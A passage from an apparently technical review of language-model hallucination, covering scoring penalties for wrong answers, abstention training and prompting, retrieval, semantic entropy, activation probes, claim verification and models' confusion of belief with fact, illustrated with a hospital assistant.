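p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2, an arithmetical slip.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would cost it 0.6 points on average.

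The same rule can turn a judgement about harm into a confidence target. A penalty of L points for a wrong answer corresponds to a target of t = L/(1 + L). If a hospital judges that a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right dose does good, its assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of just 50%.

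OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The net scores in the table are calculated from the summary's percentages and are in points per 100 questions.

| Model, 2025 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, no penalty | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
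| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, both models would score lower than one that always abstained.

The difference in accuracy also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. The extra answers raised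 GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer.

The 2026 paper also tested whether scoring can discourage developers from making a model safer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged the two answers inconsistent. This check reduced wrong answers but lowered the accuracy of all four models. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21 per question, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check because accuracy fell from 49% to 36%.

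A model told the penalty may still not respond to it sensibly. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better abstaining every time. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that announcing payoffs does shift models towards abstaining on error-prone questions, but such instructions are limited by how well a model can estimate its chance of being right.

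*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) entirely rejects the explanation of hallucination based on incentives. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its output but not the fact that it always generates something. Models do work this way, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more probable. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when only the prompt changed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that incentives affect only style.

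A more serious objection is that nobody has established how much hallucination the incentives cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name missing knowledge and rewarded guessing as causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. Until such experiments settle this, developers cannot assume that better scoring would remove most hallucinations.

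### How models recognise a subject they know

Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, have found signals that distinguish subjects the model knows from those it doesn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models for films, cities, songs and athletes. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made a model decline questions about subjects it knew, while strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about subjects it did not know.

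*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how recognising a familiar name can lead a model to hallucinate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of internal features that favours declining to answer is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. This can happen even when the model doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which Karpathy did not write. A hospital assistant might similarly recognise a common drug's name and give a wrong answer about one of its obscure interactions.

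A model may also hold the information that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others came with a text that didn't contain it. Just before each model produced its first token, the researchers compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The difference between these scores matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

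This difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But they still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each network's components, typically about 5%. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which often act too weakly to reverse the result.

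Strengthening the components that favour abstention lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate network that read the individual components made better decisions about whether to answer than the models did, which suggests that the models lose useful information when they combine the components into a single score. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an outdated dose when the current one is in the record, and the models it tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

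### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several theorems appear to show that no language model can stop hallucinating, but the theorems define hallucination differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Xu and colleagues (2024), who define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They prove that no language model can avoid such disagreement on all inputs.

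The basic idea is a diagonal argument in which models and questions are numbered, and the correct answer to each question is defined as something other than the reply of the model with the same number. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. Because the correct answers are chosen to contradict the models, the argument does not identify any ordinary question that a model must get wrong. "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination under this definition whenever the correct answer is defined as something else.

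Even if a model must fail on infinitely many inputs, those inputs may be so rare that users almost never encounter them. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) cites a reply along these lines, a paper by Suzuki and colleagues whose title includes the claim that hallucinations "can be made statistically negligible". A deployment requirement limits how often a system fails in use, so how often such inputs occur matters more than whether they exist.

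If a program may abstain, the mathematical limit applies instead to how many questions it can answer without error. Imamura (2026) illustrates this with formal mathematics in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. The axioms of ordinary arithmetic prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. This limit does not apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura stresses that the theorem does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

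Kalai and colleagues use a simple example to dispute claims that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers can answer the questions in the database, solve well-formed sums, and otherwise output "I don't know". If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. Their own lower bound allows this because the program does not imitate the distribution of text and is therefore badly calibrated in their sense. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn that their result, despite their paper's title, does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while making calibration worse.

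Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they prove that a model that produces statements outside its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not account for statements a model can work out. The calculator in the earlier example can produce a correct sum that no training text contains. The result is convincing for birthdays and other arbitrary facts, but much less so for arithmetic or reasoning.

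None of these theorems shows that an assistant must invent a penicillin allergy when it has the patient's record. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make statements that a document it has been given doesn't support, because software that can check statements against the document can remove the unsupported ones. Such checks make mistakes, and a strict check may also remove true statements. The developer has to make the checks accurate enough while still letting the assistant answer most of the clinicians' questions.

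## Methods for reducing hallucinations

Developers have four main ways to reduce hallucinations. They can get a model to decline questions it would answer wrongly, give it documents to answer from, detect answers that are probably false, or check each claim before anyone reads it. All four can fail, and each has a drawback, such as unanswered questions or a slower system.

### Training a model to abstain

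The usual method trains the model on questions with known answers. Wherever the model answers incorrectly, the developer changes the training target to "I'm not sure", and the model learns to decline similar questions. This takes a lot of work because someone has to supply the right answer to every question.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced those answers with the model's own confidence. Their method has four steps:

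1. The model answers each training question, and the software records the probability of every token in the answer.
2. The software averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a confidence score.
3. For the questions with the lowest scores, the training target becomes "I'm not sure". For the rest, it is the model's own answer, whether right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on these targets with LoRA.

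If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.4)/2, or about −0.51. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each give the same score.

The method works only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Random scores would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time. In tests on six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method's score did so 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

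After training, the models answered 700 new quiz questions. The error rates in the table are shares of attempted answers.

| Model | Wrong, before training | Wrong, trained with known answers | Wrong, trained on confidence | Questions answered after training on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
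| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The two kinds of training gave statistically indistinguishable results for every model. One method could still be better, since the researchers trained each model only once per method and used a small test, which is part of why the confidence intervals overlap.

The error rates fell mainly because the models stopped answering most questions. If the original Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,000 questions, it would get about 555 right and 445 wrong. After training on its confidence, it would answer 380, with about 318 right and 62 wrong. The training removes 383 wrong answers and 237 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a wrong answer does than a missing one.

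Confident errors are the method's main weakness, and the third step trains the model to repeat them. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer whose confidence was too high to flag. This figure must come from a more lenient cutoff than the one in the table, where wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions. Still, it suggests that a hospital using models this small would have to accept many confident errors if it wanted its assistant to answer most questions.

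### Prompting a model to abstain

Instructions in the prompt can also encourage abstention without any retraining. I-CALM, a prompt developed by Zong and colleagues, includes an instruction to state confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above 70%, since at 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

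The researchers compared I-CALM with four alternatives on PopQA, a set of questions, many about little-known subjects. The first was an ordinary prompt, and the second told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The third ranked the answers by stated confidence and kept only as many as I-CALM did. The fourth ranked them by token probability, but the researchers could use it only with Llama, where 60.5% of the answers it kept were wrong. The table covers the other methods. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, followed by the share of those answers that were wrong.

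| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to admit uncertainty | Ranked by stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 53.3% | 29.0%, 22.0% | 56.4%, 32.3% | 56.4%, 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 44.4% | 70.4%, 32.5% | 70.6%, 33.0% | 70.6%, 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3%, 68.3% | 0.2%, 12.1% | 44.7%, 57.1% | 44.7%, 51.5% |

Simply telling a model to admit uncertainty had unpredictable effects. Llama declined almost every question, while Gemini still answered 70% of them. I-CALM avoided such extremes, but it clearly outperformed ranking by stated confidence only with Llama. With GPT-5 mini, the ranking did slightly better.

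All three parts of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini's behaviour. Without the points, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence estimate, it answered only 25% and got 26% of those wrong. Removing the principles raised the share of questions it answered to 68% and its error rate to 42%.

To test whether the models had declined the questions they would have got wrong, Zong and colleagues then made them guess the answers to the questions they had declined. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 19% of those it would have got right.

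Models don't follow the announced points precisely. If GPT-5 mini had judged its chances accurately and answered only when they exceeded 70%, at least 70% of its answers would have been right, but only 64.5% were. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the required confidence from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered that share to 28.5%. Abstaining was then the best choice on every question, yet the model still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. A hospital therefore can't set the model's error rate by writing the relative harm of a wrong dose into the prompt, and has to measure how the model responds.

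### How much models decline

Some models already decline many questions without special instructions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asked for a short overview of the subject, including three specific facts. Software checked whether the answer described the right subject and, if so, whether it stated the three facts correctly. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%.

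A model can decline half the questions and still answer the rest badly. GPT-oss-20B's answers failed the check for the right subject 49.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5-mini. The larger GPT-5 declined only 10.1% of the questions and failed that check 8.2% of the time, so its greater knowledge let it answer many more questions than GPT-5-mini at almost the same error rate.

Abstention can also reduce errors without a visible loss of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described the right subject in 38.8% of cases, but Llama declined to answer 31.2% of the questions and Gemma only 2.5%. Llama therefore described the wrong subject about half as often (30.0% vs. 58.7%). The automated check agreed with human judgements of the subject in only 79% of cases, so small differences between models mean little. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

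Robertson and colleagues recommend that a model declining to answer a question also tell the user where to find the answer. For example, the hospital assistant could reply that the record contains no allergy list and suggest asking the patient or the pharmacy. A nurse could act on this reply, but might stop using the assistant if it only replied "I don't know."

### Search and retrieval

Retrieval supplies the information that a model would otherwise have to guess. A typical system works in four steps:

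1. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding.
2. It converts the user's question into an embedding too and finds the passages whose vectors are closest, often alongside an ordinary keyword search.
3. It places the best passages in the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
4. The model writes its answer.

With web search, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and can search again if they don't answer the question.

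Every step can go wrong. If the search finds the old note about amlodipine but not the current medication list, the assistant may faithfully report the old dose of 10 mg, and the citation will make the error look more trustworthy. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes tests from February 2026 in which models with search tools answered questions about BBC news reports in six languages. It lists causes of wrong answers, including a mistaken name in the question, a retrieved document that lacks the necessary facts, and poor training in the document's language.

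Search results can also contradict one another. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. On the hardest set, models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, scored close to zero. The researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, so these scores do not indicate how often ordinary searches fail.

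### What search changed in HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests search in more detail. The benchmark has 950 starting questions, 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

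For the three subjects other than programming, the researchers graded 100 conversations per model and subject, with five claims from each answer. An automated grader counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the grader counted the whole answer as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, function or argument.

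The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
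| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but with search Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal cases. These differences of two or three points may be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that search brought no measurable benefit in either case.

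On research papers, search was much better at preventing invented sources than at ensuring that real ones supported the claims. The share of Claude's claims with a missing or wrong source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, these shares fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have relied on abstracts or summaries. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often than GPT did, and research papers less often, which probably explains part of the gap between them.

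These rates count a true claim as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so they do not measure how often the models stated falsehoods. The questions also concern specialised subjects, and the instruction to cite everything forces a model without search to recall references from memory. The strict definition is still the right one for a hospital that wants clinicians to verify answers by following the citations, because a citation that doesn't support the claim wastes the clinician's time or gives false reassurance. Both companies have released several newer models since this test.

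Mistakes can carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn on legal cases but fall in programming, apparently because the follow-up programming questions were narrower. A hospital could limit carried-over mistakes by checking a summary before the assistant uses it to answer further questions.

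More reasoning does not reliably make up for a lack of search. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer answers when they reason more, and longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

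Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that invented titles are absent from the training data, while obscure ones appear just often enough to prompt a guess. A system that searches only when the model declines to answer could therefore skip the search for obscure items, where it is most needed.

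### Detecting unstable answers with semantic entropy

A detector estimates whether an answer is likely to be false without looking up the facts. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), relies on the tendency of invented details to change from one attempt to the next. The simplest version has four steps:

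1. The model answers the same question several times, with a temperature above zero.
2. Another language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates p, the share of answers in each group.
4. It computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, and flags the answer if H is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a doctor asks for the amlodipine dose and the software samples ten answers. Seven mean 5 mg a day, two mean 10 mg, and one gives 2.5 mg. The entropy is

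H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed in meaning, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Grouping by meaning matters because the seven correct answers might all be worded differently. Entropy calculated from the exact wording could reach 2.30 even if all ten answers gave the same dose. The hospital would choose the threshold by testing the method on questions whose answers its pharmacists know.

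The method needs no training data or access to the model's weights, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing them adds to that. Checking a long summary takes even more, because the software has to split it into claims and turn each into a question for the model to answer repeatedly.

Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers give the old 10 mg dose, the entropy is 0 and the answer passes. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found this weakness in a related detector. It combines the agreement among three answers (A), their similarity to the answer to a reworded question (P), and the share of words that appear in the supplied text (C). It blocks the answer if

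1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55.

With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the detector failed to flag seven wrong answers to ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. The model consistently repeated one source's claim in words from the text, so none of the three signals indicated an error. Many patient records contain such conflicts, for example between a current medication list and an outdated note.

An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient caught all ten conflicts, but it also made each model decline one of ten questions it could have answered. The detector blocked none of the answerable questions. The instruction was less dependable with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which abstained on 62 of 100 questions when given no text to answer from, while the detector blocked all 100. But C is always zero without a text, and the model wasn't supposed to answer any of these questions, so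 a detector that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. Hintsanen used only 50 questions in the main test, and all three models are now old.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the token if the total is above a threshold. A developer trains the weights on answers in which people or software have marked the hallucinations. The probe then runs while the model writes, without requiring the model to generate extra answers.

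Probes can detect hallucinations in long answers better than semantic entropy does. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations, using web searches to label the training examples. They measured how often each detector gave an invented item a higher score than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe achieved 0.90 and semantic entropy 0.71.

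Nguyen and colleagues found similar evidence in 2026. A small network that used a model's components as input was better than the model itself at classifying questions as answerable or not. Asaria and colleagues' confidence score is simpler than a probe because it uses only the probabilities of the output tokens. Its results of 0.73 to 0.86 are on the same scale as the probe's 0.90, but they come from short quiz answers and smaller models, so the comparison doesn't show which signal is better.

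Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided the activations differ from those for a true statement. It probably can't catch a falsehood that the model learned in the same way as its true facts. The developer also needs access to the activations, which most hospitals that rent a commercial model don't have, and must train a new probe when the model changes. Because the training examples determine which errors a probe detects, one trained on invented citations may miss a wrong dose.

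### Checking each claim

Verification looks for evidence instead of measuring doubt. The automated grader in HalluHard illustrates how it works, although the researchers used it to score answers, not to correct them:

1. A language model extracts individual claims and their citations from the answer.
2. It writes search queries for each claim and stops when it has enough evidence, after at most five rounds.
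3. Software downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDF files, and selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A model judges whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

A system in use would add one more step, in which it deletes, rewrites or flags every claim that failed.

Checkers seem to judge claims better when they read the full source, as Fan and colleagues' checker does. The older checker by Wei and colleagues reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues compared both checkers with human judgements of whether sources supported about 120 claims. Their checker agreed with the humans 87.9% of the time and the older one 81.8%, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The gap between the checkers is only about seven claims, so this is weak evidence.

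Verification takes several model calls per claim, which can make a long answer slow and expensive to check. It is still far cheaper than human checking, since two people needed about ten hours to check 120 claims. Developers can save money by using a small model first. In KGHaluBench, a fast model trained to recognise whether one text implies another accepts the facts that an answer clearly states. Only the remaining facts go to a larger language model, which checks again if the two models disagree. This procedure agreed with human judgements of individual facts 87.7% of the time.

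Automated checkers can also flag correct claims. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, independently of one another, and a patient summary contains 30 claims, all correct. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the software deletes flagged claims automatically, it will remove correct information from nearly half of such summaries, and that information could be a real allergy. Showing the flagged claim to a clinician next to the relevant part of the record is safer but takes the clinician's time.

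A checker also misses errors that it shares with the model it checks. Suppose an assistant makes 100 false claims and the checker overlooks 10% of them at random, so 10 reach the user. If the checker shares the misconception behind 40 of the claims, it will accept all 40 and overlook about 6 of the other 60, so about 46 reach the user. Shared misconceptions are more likely when the same model does both jobs, but a different model isn't fully independent either, as the results on majority voting showed. Giving the checker the patient's record helps, because it then has to compare two texts instead of relying on what it learned in training. The checker can still misread an ambiguous note the same way the assistant did.

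An outside tool that does not use a language model avoids many of these shared errors. A registry lookup can check whether a software package exists, and a database query can compare the dose in an answer with the one in the current medication list. But these tools can check only narrow questions about facts stored in a structured form. For instance, the registry lookup would not flag a malicious package that an attacker had registered under a name invented by a model.

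### Comparing and combining the methods

The table lists semantic entropy and probes separately, and likewise the two kinds of verification, because they miss different errors.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Questions on which the model has low confidence | Confident errors | Withholds some right answers |
| Retrieval | Errors from missing or outdated knowledge | Misread, conflicting or irrelevant sources | Search time, longer prompts and upkeep of the documents |
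| Semantic entropy | Answers whose meaning changes between attempts | Errors the model repeats every time | About ten times the computation |
| Activation probe | Errors that leave a recognisable pattern in the activations | Falsehoods the model learned like facts, and kinds of error absent from the probe's training | Access to the model and labelled examples |
| Check by a second model | Claims that the evidence doesn't support | Errors both models make | Several model calls per claim, and false alarms |
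| Check by an outside tool | Names and numbers that don't match a trusted database | Anything the database doesn't cover | Building and maintaining the database |

The hospital assistant needs to retrieve information from the patient's record, because no training data contains a new patient's current dose. The most useful addition would be to check every dose and allergy in its output directly against the structured parts of the record. This check takes little compute and catches the most dangerous errors even when the model is confident. A second model could check the free-text statements, and the assistant could abstain when two parts of the record disagree.

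Adding a method helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. When Hintsanen combined the instruction to abstain with the detector, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no better than with the instruction alone, which had already prevented every hallucination in the 50-question test. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of hallucinations fell from three to two. False refusals also add up. If abstention withholds 10% of an assistant's correct answers and a checker then blocks 5% of the rest, clinicians receive 85.5% of the correct answers. The hospital therefore can't predict the final hallucination rate by multiplying the published reductions for separate methods, and has to measure both hallucinations and coverage on the complete system.

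## When a small change in the input produces a hallucination

If an assistant gives the right amlodipine dose to a doctor who spells the drug correctly, but an outdated dose to one who types "amlodipne", it is unstable and also hallucinates. Most tests would record only part of this problem. Stability tests such as Brittlebench measure lost accuracy without separating false statements from refusals, while hallucination tests usually include only one wording of each question. A few experiments show how the two failures occur together.

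### Confusing what a user believes with what is true

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested whether models can separate what a person believes from what is true. An extended version with 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. In its most quoted task, the prompt states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, which the 2024 version did not include, fell from over 90% to 14.4%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

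These figures measure how accurately GPT-4o reported what the user had said, not how often it hallucinated. It usually recognised the false claims as false, scoring 93.4% when asked whether they were true. The two percentages also come from different claims, not from two wordings of the same claim. But the highlights page of the AI Index puts them straight after the hallucination rates of 22% to 94% from AA-Omniscience, as if they came from the same benchmark. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) then cites them as evidence that hallucination rates are unstable, which Suzgun and colleagues did not measure.

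Another comparison in the study is closer to a test of stability. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", models released since GPT-4o correctly confirmed that the person held it 95% of the time, compared with 62.6% for "I believe that X". According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

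In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT replies that the 10% figure is a myth. This reply fails to answer the question, but it isn't a hallucination because it contains no false statement. "No, you don't believe that" would be a hallucination because the prompt contradicts it, but an accuracy score counts both replies as wrong.

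The wording of the belief makes a large difference. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten open-weight models and 18 expressions. With "I vaguely remember", the models confirmed true claims 50 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was 28 points with "I believe", and with "I seriously doubt" the models confirmed false claims 14 points more often than true ones. Changing "I am 80% confident" to "I am 100% confident" lowered the five largest models' accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points.

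Nguyen and Salim suspected that the models were answering whether the claim was true instead of the question asked. They tested this by adding an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed the user's attitude to a false claim.

| Expression | No instruction | Told to fact-check | Allowed to fact-check | Told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
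| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The results support the proposed explanation, but because the right answer is always yes, an instruction that merely made the models say yes more often would also raise these scores. To address that possibility, a second experiment reduced how strongly the model's answer drew on the words of the claim. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%, while its accuracy at judging whether such claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved little or inconsistently.

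More reasoning may not solve the problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models are less affected by changed prompts in tests about other people's beliefs, but DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

A hospital should not forbid the assistant from fact-checking altogether, because that could stop it from correcting a dangerous mistake. If a patient believes she is allergic to penicillin but tests have ruled this out, the summary should record both her belief and the test results, since the belief may lead her to refuse the drug. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, recommends registering the belief first and then checking it.

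### A false detail in the question

Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false detail they should have questioned. In a question to chatbots, the British consumer group Which? deliberately gave the annual limit for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules.

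In a *Communications Medicine* study, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one laboratory test, physical sign or disease that does not exist, and gave them to six language models. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Instructing the models to rely on clinically validated information lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce the rate, so random sampling was not the main cause. Majority voting would therefore probably leave many of these errors in place.

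A model that repeats an invented disease from its prompt is faithful to the prompt but wrong about medicine. Adding an invented detail also changes the meaning of the input, because a good answer should now question that detail. A hospital should therefore test planted details separately from typing errors. Newer models may do better, since Fan and colleagues found that models declined questions about invented items more readily than questions about obscure real ones. But an invented test result among twenty real ones is probably harder to notice than an invented item that the question asks about directly.

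### What changes inside the model

A misspelling could produce a false answer in two ways. The model might still represent the fact properly but go wrong when turning it into an answer, or the misspelling might disturb the representation itself. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for the second effect in ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

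1. They take true and false statements from four datasets and alter them with typing errors, random punctuation, unusual word order, or translation into French or Spanish.
2. They run each statement through the model and record its activations at the last token.
3. They train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and measure how often it gives a true statement the higher score (0.5 is chance).
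4. They compare that score with how unfamiliar the altered statements look to the model.

The measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

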